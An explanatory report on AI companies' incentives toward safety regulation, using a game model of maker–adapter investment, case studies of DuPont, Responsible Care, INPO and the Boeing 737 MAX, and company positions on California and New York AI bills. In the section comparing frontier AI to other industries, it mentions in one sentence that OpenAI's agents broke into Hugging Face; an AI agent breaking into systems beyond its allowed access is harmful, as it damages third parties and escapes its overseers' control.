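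It is hard to know how well such statements predict lobbying. In the race game, both companies would sincerely vote for a law that binds both. But each would prefer that only the other slowed down, and a public call for general restraint might bring that about while committing the company that makes it to nothing. An executive would therefore post the same message whether or not they were sincere. Support for an enforceable law that covers the executive's own company is better evidence of how that company will lobby.

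*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams. Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of liability. Those terms would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agreed with him about the federal floor and liability but doubted that the testing and audit duties would change much, since the major companies already test their models and a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could.

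A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It argues that shared standards would let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). As evidence, OpenAI cited how its own September pause had hurt it competitively, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

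That is a clear statement of the race argument, but Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that the post mentions no law or government action. OpenAI also wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A limit that outsiders cannot check would not stop a company from cheating. Still, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, so leaving them out of one post does not mean it rejects them.

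*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. The executives had been much more receptive in September, when the only firm commitment on offer was voluntary. Even that commitment has narrowed in practice. The companies have let evaluators in but, according to thezvi, have not given them full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

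Meanwhile both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November and then delayed the initial training of its next one until January, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on CNBC. The delay of at least six weeks is a real sacrifice, though it is easiest for a company in the lead to make. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei asked for a legal speed limit. Investors may have thought that a slowdown would not hurt profits, or that Congress would not pass one, but one day's price movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence of either.

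Given all this, my best guess is that the companies will support rules that visibly bind their rivals and resist rules that bind them before their rivals. Their general statements are a poor guide to how they will treat a particular bill.

### When one company builds on another's model

Many AI products pass through two companies in turn. One makes a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this relationship as a game with the following moves:

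1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels for the maker, the adapter or both.
2. The maker invests in the model's safety and performance, or drops out.
3. The adapter adds more safety and performance, or drops out.
4. Customers pay more for a safer and better product, and the two companies share the revenue.

Each company's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own investment, and that cost grows with the square of the investment. In the paper's simplest example, the companies split the revenue equally, and spending on safety does not affect the cost of performance, so we can look at safety separately. If the maker brings safety to level m and the adapter raises it to s, then

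maker's profit from safety = s/2 − m²

adapter's profit from safety = s/2 − (s − m)²

With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, because adding more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The same formulas give the other rows of the table.

| Minimum for the maker | Minimum for the final product | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
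| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

A minimum of 0.4 for the adapter lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The maker knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 even without help, so it stops spending on safety, and the adapter does only what the minimum requires. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some weak rule on adapters that backfires, provided both companies would otherwise invest in safety and performance. The effect also appeared in simulations that let the companies bargain over their shares of the revenue.

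When only the maker has to work to meet a minimum of 0.5, the rule raises safety, but the maker pays for it and the adapter benefits. In this respect it resembles the state laws that cover only frontier developers.

With minimums of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from safety rises by a third. Without the law, each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but collects only half the revenue from it, so each adds too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the adapter moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. The maker knows this, so it would not trust the promise without the law. As the last row shows, the two minimums can triple the level of safety before the companies' profits fall back to what they were without a rule. If the regulator raises both minimums further in the same proportion, both companies earn less than they would without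 a rule.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they don't, neither company invests in it without a law, so no weak rule can backfire and there is no shared gain. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, who would be most of the victims of a catastrophe. It also has only one maker, so there is no race between makers, and a regulator that can measure safety on one scale and punish every breach. It assumes that the adapter can't make the AI model less safe, although the paper notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) sometimes does.

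The proof that both companies can gain also covers only minimums slightly above what they would choose anyway. It may fail where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, because the market then already rewards both companies for investing. The paper is therefore a better argument against weak rules aimed only at adapters than for expecting companies to recover the cost of rules against catastrophe.

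### Customers who pay for certified safety

Customers often can't tell how safe an AI product is, so they have little reason to pay extra for one that claims to be safer. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how the same problem can drive good used cars off the market. Buyers who can't recognise a good car offer only an average price, so the owners of good cars keep them. A compulsory audit with a published result could let a careful developer charge more for a safer product.

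By Alexander's estimate, such a rule would need to increase a leading developer's sales only slightly to cover the cost of testing. A developer could hire an auditor without a law, but customers might suspect it of choosing a lenient one. A law can also apply to careless companies, whose accidents might frighten customers away from the whole industry. That fear helped lead American nuclear operators to set up an institute to inspect one another.

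But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that stays within its permissions, but it has no more reason than anyone else to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Certification therefore helps most with catastrophic risks that have the same causes as everyday failures. These risks probably include some forms of loss of control.

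Amodei describes a similar pressure from employees. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. thezvi likes this but worries that some recruits name a practice just to show they fit in. If the effect is as strong as Amodei believes, a law that made safety practices easier to compare would strengthen it.

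### Cheaper methods discovered under regulation

Companies can be wrong about what safety costs. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, and that the savings may cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) objected in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that this claim, known as the Porter hypothesis, depends on regulators finding profits that companies have overlooked.

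Innovation usually makes a rule less expensive for companies than it first looks, but seldom removes the whole cost. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and colleagues, 2013) reviews two decades of studies and finds fairly clear evidence that stricter environmental rules lead to more innovation, but mixed evidence that they improve business performance. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimates that American air-quality rules reduced productivity by about 4.8 per cent at polluting plants in the counties with the strictest rules.

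AI safety methods are much newer than pollution control, so there may be more cheap ones left to find. Whether companies look for them depends on how the legislature writes the rule. A company benefits from finding a cheaper method if the rule requires a result, such as reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour, but not if it requires a particular test. Companies also pay to comply before they see the savings, so they may fight a rule that they would find quite cheap five years later.

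### Rules that cost rivals more

A rule can also raise a company's profit by hurting its competitors, a strategy that *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes. Suppose a rule costs every developer $25 million a year. A small developer that was earning $20 million a year shuts down, and a large one gains customers who bring it $60 million in profit. The large company is $35 million better off, whether the $25 million pays for good tests or useless forms. If it supports the rule for this reason, its support is not evidence about whether the rule improves safety.

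A company can get the same advantage from a law that requires what it already does. In his first essay, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Such a law would add little to Anthropic's costs but would raise its competitors' costs. It would also help to end a race, so the request is equally consistent with selfish and public-spirited motives.

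AI bills usually contain size thresholds, which weaken Sacks's charge that regulation favours the big companies. The FRONTIER Act and the laws of California and New York all apply some duties only to developers with large revenues. A start-up below the threshold avoids the extra cost, so those duties put large companies at a disadvantage. But the rules can still favour the biggest companies over those just above a threshold, because testing can take a noticeable share of a smaller company's revenue. A company just below the threshold also has a reason not to grow.

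However, an exempt company that trains frontier models is also the rival in the race game that the rule doesn't cover, and it may be dangerous itself. How often this happens depends on what the threshold measures. The EU's AI Act uses computation to sort companies, while California's failed SB 1047 also used money invested, as Laufer and colleagues note. A computation threshold covers anyone who trains at that scale, but a revenue threshold misses a well-funded newcomer that has built a dangerous model and not yet sold much. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a newcomer would qualify as a frontier developer by its computation but still escape the heaviest duties. A higher revenue threshold protects more small companies from costs that favour the incumbents, but it also leaves more companies in the race free to go fast.

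## What happened in other industries that helped write their own safety rules?

Companies in several industries have helped write their own safety rules, and researchers or investigators have since examined some of the results. Four well-documented cases concern ozone-depleting chemicals, toxic pollution, nuclear power and aircraft. These cases can show how industry support leads to safety or fails to, but not how often, because they are famous partly for having gone very well or very badly.

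### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, questioned the science and lobbied against limits for the next decade, though it promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

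American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most of them (Sunstein, 2007). The ban left American producers with too many factories and low prices. By the early 1980s, DuPont earned only about 3 per cent after tax on its CFC sales, which made up about 2 per cent of its revenue (Smith, 1998).

DuPont had identified possible replacements for CFCs in the 1970s but stopped funding the research, because the replacements cost more and customers wouldn't switch while CFCs were on sale. A law could change that, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air*. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them, but a worldwide market would exist only if governments created it. DuPont (1986) publicly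 estimated that it could introduce alternatives in volume within roughly five years, given the necessary incentives.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the next year DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85 per cent cut in production. DuPont preferred a slower treaty to a fast American law because the treaty would also bind its European competitors.

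The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, gave developing countries longer, and included the threat of trade sanctions. These terms were much stricter than the freeze DuPont had endorsed. American negotiators had demanded a 95 per cent cut, and the U.S. Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. DuPont's support made a treaty easier to reach, but governments decided how strict it would be.

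The EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States $21 billion and to bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165. Sunstein warns that the agency may have had an interest in a favourable answer, but even if it had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still exceed the costs. The treaty cost less than expected because companies found cheaper methods.

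DuPont invested more than $500 million in alternatives to CFCs and gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the replacements.

The 1987 treaty was only a partial solution, as Falkner (2005) points out, and later revisions, in which business played a key role, turned it into a phase-out. Since peaking around 2000, levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The hole's size still varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, but a NASA scientist estimated that it could have been 1 to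 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Researchers expect the hole to close by the 2070s.

People still disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Its managers credited science. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the position had evolved with the best available evidence, and a colleague told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week the company decided to stop production.

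The timing gives this account some support. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still defending production in a letter to senators, according to a Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*. Later that month an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and less than a week later DuPont announced a complete phase-out.

Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company made its real decision in 1986, when it was still uncertain what had caused the ozone hole but the commercial case for replacements was already clear. Sunstein thinks the company's reasons are unclear, but that public relations and the market for new products both mattered.

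The European producers are good evidence that profit mattered. They had access to the same science but had more to lose, because they still sold CFCs for spray cans, and they resisted for longer. Science may still explain the date of the phase-out, because the panel's findings made stricter laws very likely. Environmental campaigners could welcome the decision without knowing which reason mattered more. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," one of their lawyers said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

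Whatever its motive, DuPont supported a rule that worked, which contradicts the claim that companies support only weak rules. But it had resisted for twelve years, and it gave its support when its product earned little and the likely alternative was a harsher American law.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies shared the blame with careless ones. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in 1989 to improve its members' safety and, through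 that, their reputation.

The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices that a company should have in place, but did not specify what results it should achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target, and a scheme to save office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. Companies could therefore largely decide how much to spend on the programme.

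King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these owned about a third of the plants. The study worked like this:

1. Add up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, counting the more poisonous ones more heavily.
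2. Predict each plant's releases from its number of employees, its branch of the industry and the year.
3. Score the plant by how far its actual releases exceed the prediction, and average the scores of a company's plants.
4. Compare how fast members' and non-members' scores improved each year, allowing for differences such as size and how dirty they were to begin with.

Members were dirtier than similar companies at the start and then improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. They therefore hesitate to say that the programme made members worse, but they found no sign that it helped.

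Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so members did cut their emissions. But after the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by only about 2 for members.

King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to deflect criticism, since they could point to their membership and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they had done what the programme required. Cunningham (1994) had identified similar collective-action problems in *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council. A more innocent explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully than their rivals did and so appeared to pollute more.

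Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants. The same researchers found a different result for accidents, which are closer to catastrophic risk than routine pollution is. Their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of roughly two-thirds. Both estimates depend on a statistical correction for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

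If both are right, externalities offer an explanation. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A code without penalties may help companies do what already pays, such as avoiding explosions, without making them do anything else.

The industry later moved towards outside checks. An industry spokesman, responding to the research in the student newspaper at Lenox's university, said the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has since written in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from governments or campaigners.

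### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and one of the two reactors partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor stayed shut for more than six years.

Every other reactor owner suffered too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped issuing new licences for a time and ordered changes at plants across the country. Another accident might have ended the industry.

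Reactor owners also shared the cost of serious accidents, and Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the industry's response *Hostages of Each Other*. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more harm than the plant's own insurance covers, all reactor owners have to contribute. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now roughly $160 million.

Within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the owners of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They wanted to prevent a second accident and to keep the government from taking closer control of their plants. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. The chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose own companies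 could be hurt by an accident at that plant.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, also considers the grades when it sets premiums. It requires its members to belong to INPO, and a utility that ignored INPO could lose its cover.

The NRC's power to close a plant backed up both. King and Lenox note that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

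Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed the limits of what INPO could do alone. INPO had criticised the plant for years to little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its chairman and president soon left.

By 2010, INPO's budget was about $100 million a year, or about $1 million per reactor. A large reactor loses roughly that much when it is out of service for a day or so, so the programme could pay for itself by preventing a few breakdowns.

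Emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, the plants' electricity output rose from a little over half of what they could have produced to nearly nine-tenths. Safer operation was also more profitable, which is a large part of why the owners accepted it.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. The United States has had no meltdown since 1979, but meltdowns were rare before INPO too.

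INPO also missed problems. In 2002, during an inspection that the NRC had demanded, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to employees of the company whose aircraft it is certifying. From 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself, under FAA supervision. Manufacturers wanted faster approvals, and the FAA lacked the staff to do all the work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking all of it back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

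In October 2018, with the industry's support, Congress passed a law that pressed the FAA to delegate more. Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with a faulty sensor. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. When that one failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

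Boeing had a financial reason to downplay MCAS. It had marketed the aircraft as one that pilots of older 737s could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the most detailed official findings in September 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

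An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had reached similar conclusions in 2019. It found signs of undue pressure on the delegated employees and found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge it.

The FAA also did badly at the work it kept for itself. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after the analysis.

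In December 2020 Congress partly reversed course with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The agency may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

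Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA had relied on it for decades, and American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. The system failed when Boeing had a strong reason to hide a problem and the FAA knew too little to find it.

Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than a second sensor and simulator training would have cost. If Boeing had correctly weighed its own expected losses, it would have paid for both. A rule that made it listen to its own engineers could therefore have saved lives and increased its profits.

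### When industry support went with safety

Three conditions recur in the cases that went well. The industry had a safer method it could afford, one company's failure hurt the others, and somebody outside the industry could punish companies that cheated.

| | Affordable safer method | Losses shared across the industry | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, once limits created a market | Partly: public alarm and regulation affected every producer | Strong: national laws and trade sanctions |
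| Responsible Care | For some pollution | Reputation only | None within the programme |
| INPO | Yes, and it raised output | Yes: reputation, regulation and money | Strong: the NRC, with an insurer as well |
| Boeing | Yes | Few | Weak in practice |

The ozone treaty and INPO had strong enforcement, while Responsible Care and Boeing did not. Sharing a reputation did not make chemical companies cut emissions faster, and Boeing did not use an affordable fix that was available. These cases suggest that enforcement matters most, and they also fit what economic theory predicts about cheating.

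Still, three conditions that can each be present or absent combine in eight ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases also differ in other respects, such as how many companies were involved and how easily anyone could measure the harm. Adding the tobacco industry or the history of drug law might change the pattern. Selecting safety rules to study without knowing how each turned out, and including little-known ones, would provide better evidence.

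### How frontier AI compares

AI companies can afford safer methods for some hazards. They can isolate test environments better, monitor agents more closely and block requests for help with weapons, all without giving up their main product. But for the more extreme risks, nobody has an equivalent of DuPont's replacement chemicals, which would be an equally capable model that its developer knows it can control.

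AI companies are also in nearly the opposite commercial position to DuPont's. CFCs were an old, low-margin product that brought in 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their sales are growing very fast. DuPont could expect a better market if CFCs were limited, but a limit on capability would hurt AI companies by restricting the product they most want to sell, unless it also slowed their rivals enough to make up for the loss.

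One AI company's failure can hurt the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians called for rules on every frontier developer, much as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to new rules for every reactor. But no law makes Anthropic help pay for the damage if an OpenAI model causes a disaster. Most electric utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies and regulated prices, so they could share safety information without losing customers to one another. AI companies compete for the same customers, and may gain some when a competitor has an accident.

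Congress could give frontier developers more of a shared interest by copying the Price-Anderson arrangement and making them all help pay compensation after a catastrophe. Each would then have a reason to watch the others. But the same law limits the nuclear industry's total liability, and a limit would weaken the incentive to prevent the disasters whose damages most exceed what a company can pay.

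Of these conditions, frontier AI in the United States most clearly lacks outside enforcement. State fines are small, and the evaluators now inside the companies are there by invitation. No federal agency can shut down an unsafe model the way the NRC can shut down an unsafe reactor. Agencies also have no measure as good as the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere or the number of emergency reactor shutdowns, so even a powerful regulator would find it harder to tell whether its rules were working.

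The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would supply part of this, and they share features with both INPO and the Boeing system. Each verifier would work for the developer it judges, which gives it a reason to please its client. But it would also have to refer imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce, much as INPO twice did with the NRC. This could work if a verifier can fail a client and still find other work, and if the Secretary has staff who understand the models well enough to check the verifier's reports.

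## Which AI rules have companies supported, and which have they fought?

Since 2024, frontier developers have taken sides on AI legislation, with measures that range from a voluntary promise to a ban on releasing dangerous models. Cost explains most of their positions, but they have also fought rules that would have cost them very little.

The table covers five measures. Google and Meta often leave it to trade groups such as CCIA and TechNet to oppose measures publicly. A group's position is weaker evidence of what any one member wants than that member's own statement.

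| Measure | Main duties | Penalties | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly audit, no release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | Elon Musk; Anthropic, faintly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, trade groups |
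| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025, voluntary) | Safety plan, risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident reports | None for staying out; the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign; trade groups criticised it |
| California SB 53 (2025, law) | Published safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Anthropic; Meta, mildly, once it had passed | OpenAI, trade groups |
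| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic and OpenAI, after the governor softened it | Trade groups |
| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed | No leading American developer |

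The two extremes, SB 1047 and the accord, fit the cost argument well. SB 1047 had the largest penalties and the only ban on release, and most of the industry fought it. All the leading American developers signed the accord, which no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the president said he would name someone to oversee it.

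The European code is harder to classify as supported or fought. Signing it gives a company a simple way to show that it obeys the AI Act, but companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. A company may therefore reject the code for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

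A company's signature is also weak evidence of what it did while officials were writing the rules. Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had pressed European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the Act's "high risk" category. OpenAI signed the code two years later.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote to him in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should deal with such risks instead. Meta gives away the weights of many of its models, so it had a particular reason to worry about being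 held responsible for what other people did with them.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit what the state could enforce before harm occurred. He removed the regulator from the bill and restricted the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, said California should probably pass the bill.

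Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. According to Anthropic, the group endorsed a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, mostly around disclosure. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

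| Provision | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it, publish it with redactions | Write it, follow it, publish it with redactions |
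| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Cloud computing companies | Check who is buying enough computing power to train a covered model | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
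| Report on each new model | Not required in public | Added |
| Risks from a model used inside the company | Covered by the general duty of care | Added: regular summaries to the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a second, compared with $1 million for each violation under SB 53. SB 53 also left out SB 1047's ban on release, the only provision in either bill that could directly impose a long delay on a developer. An intermediate draft of SB 53 would have brought back yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

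SB 53 does include some requirements that SB 1047 lacked. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and the largest must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use. These requirements cost little, but the second covers a danger that a rule about releases would miss.

Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm approval, then formally endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* attributes the endorsement to impatience with Washington and reports that Anthropic had considered the lessons of SB 1047's failure. Meta, which had raised concerns about SB 1047, called SB 53 a step in the right direction. The trade groups and OpenAI opposed both bills, but after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed its provisions for aligning with federal rules.

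Support rose as the cost fell, which fits the cost argument. But OpenAI still fought the bill, although complying had become cheap for it too. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei had pointed out in a June 2025 newspaper article that Anthropic already published how it tested its models and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might stop publishing as their models became more powerful. So SB 53 would have required OpenAI to keep doing much of what it already did.

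### The RAISE Act

New York's law went through a similar process in less time. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it.

The June version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version has no release ban or audit requirement, and it cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also defines large developers by their revenue, as California does, whereas the June version used their spending on computing.

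New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days. Unlike California, New York also gained an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write further rules for frontier developers. That office could matter more than the fines, because it can tighten the requirements without new legislation.

Trade groups that represent Google and Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticised the version the legislature passed in June as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final law. Anthropic now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has advocated. It did advocate the final law, but it did not endorse the stricter June version.

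### Which government makes the rules

OpenAI's dispute with California in 2025 was mainly about who should regulate it, since it wanted commitments made elsewhere to count in place of the state's rules. It has since begun working state by state as well, which its chief strategist calls "reverse federalism", according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). If enough states pass matching laws, a company gets something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president helps fund a political committee that wants federal law to override the states.

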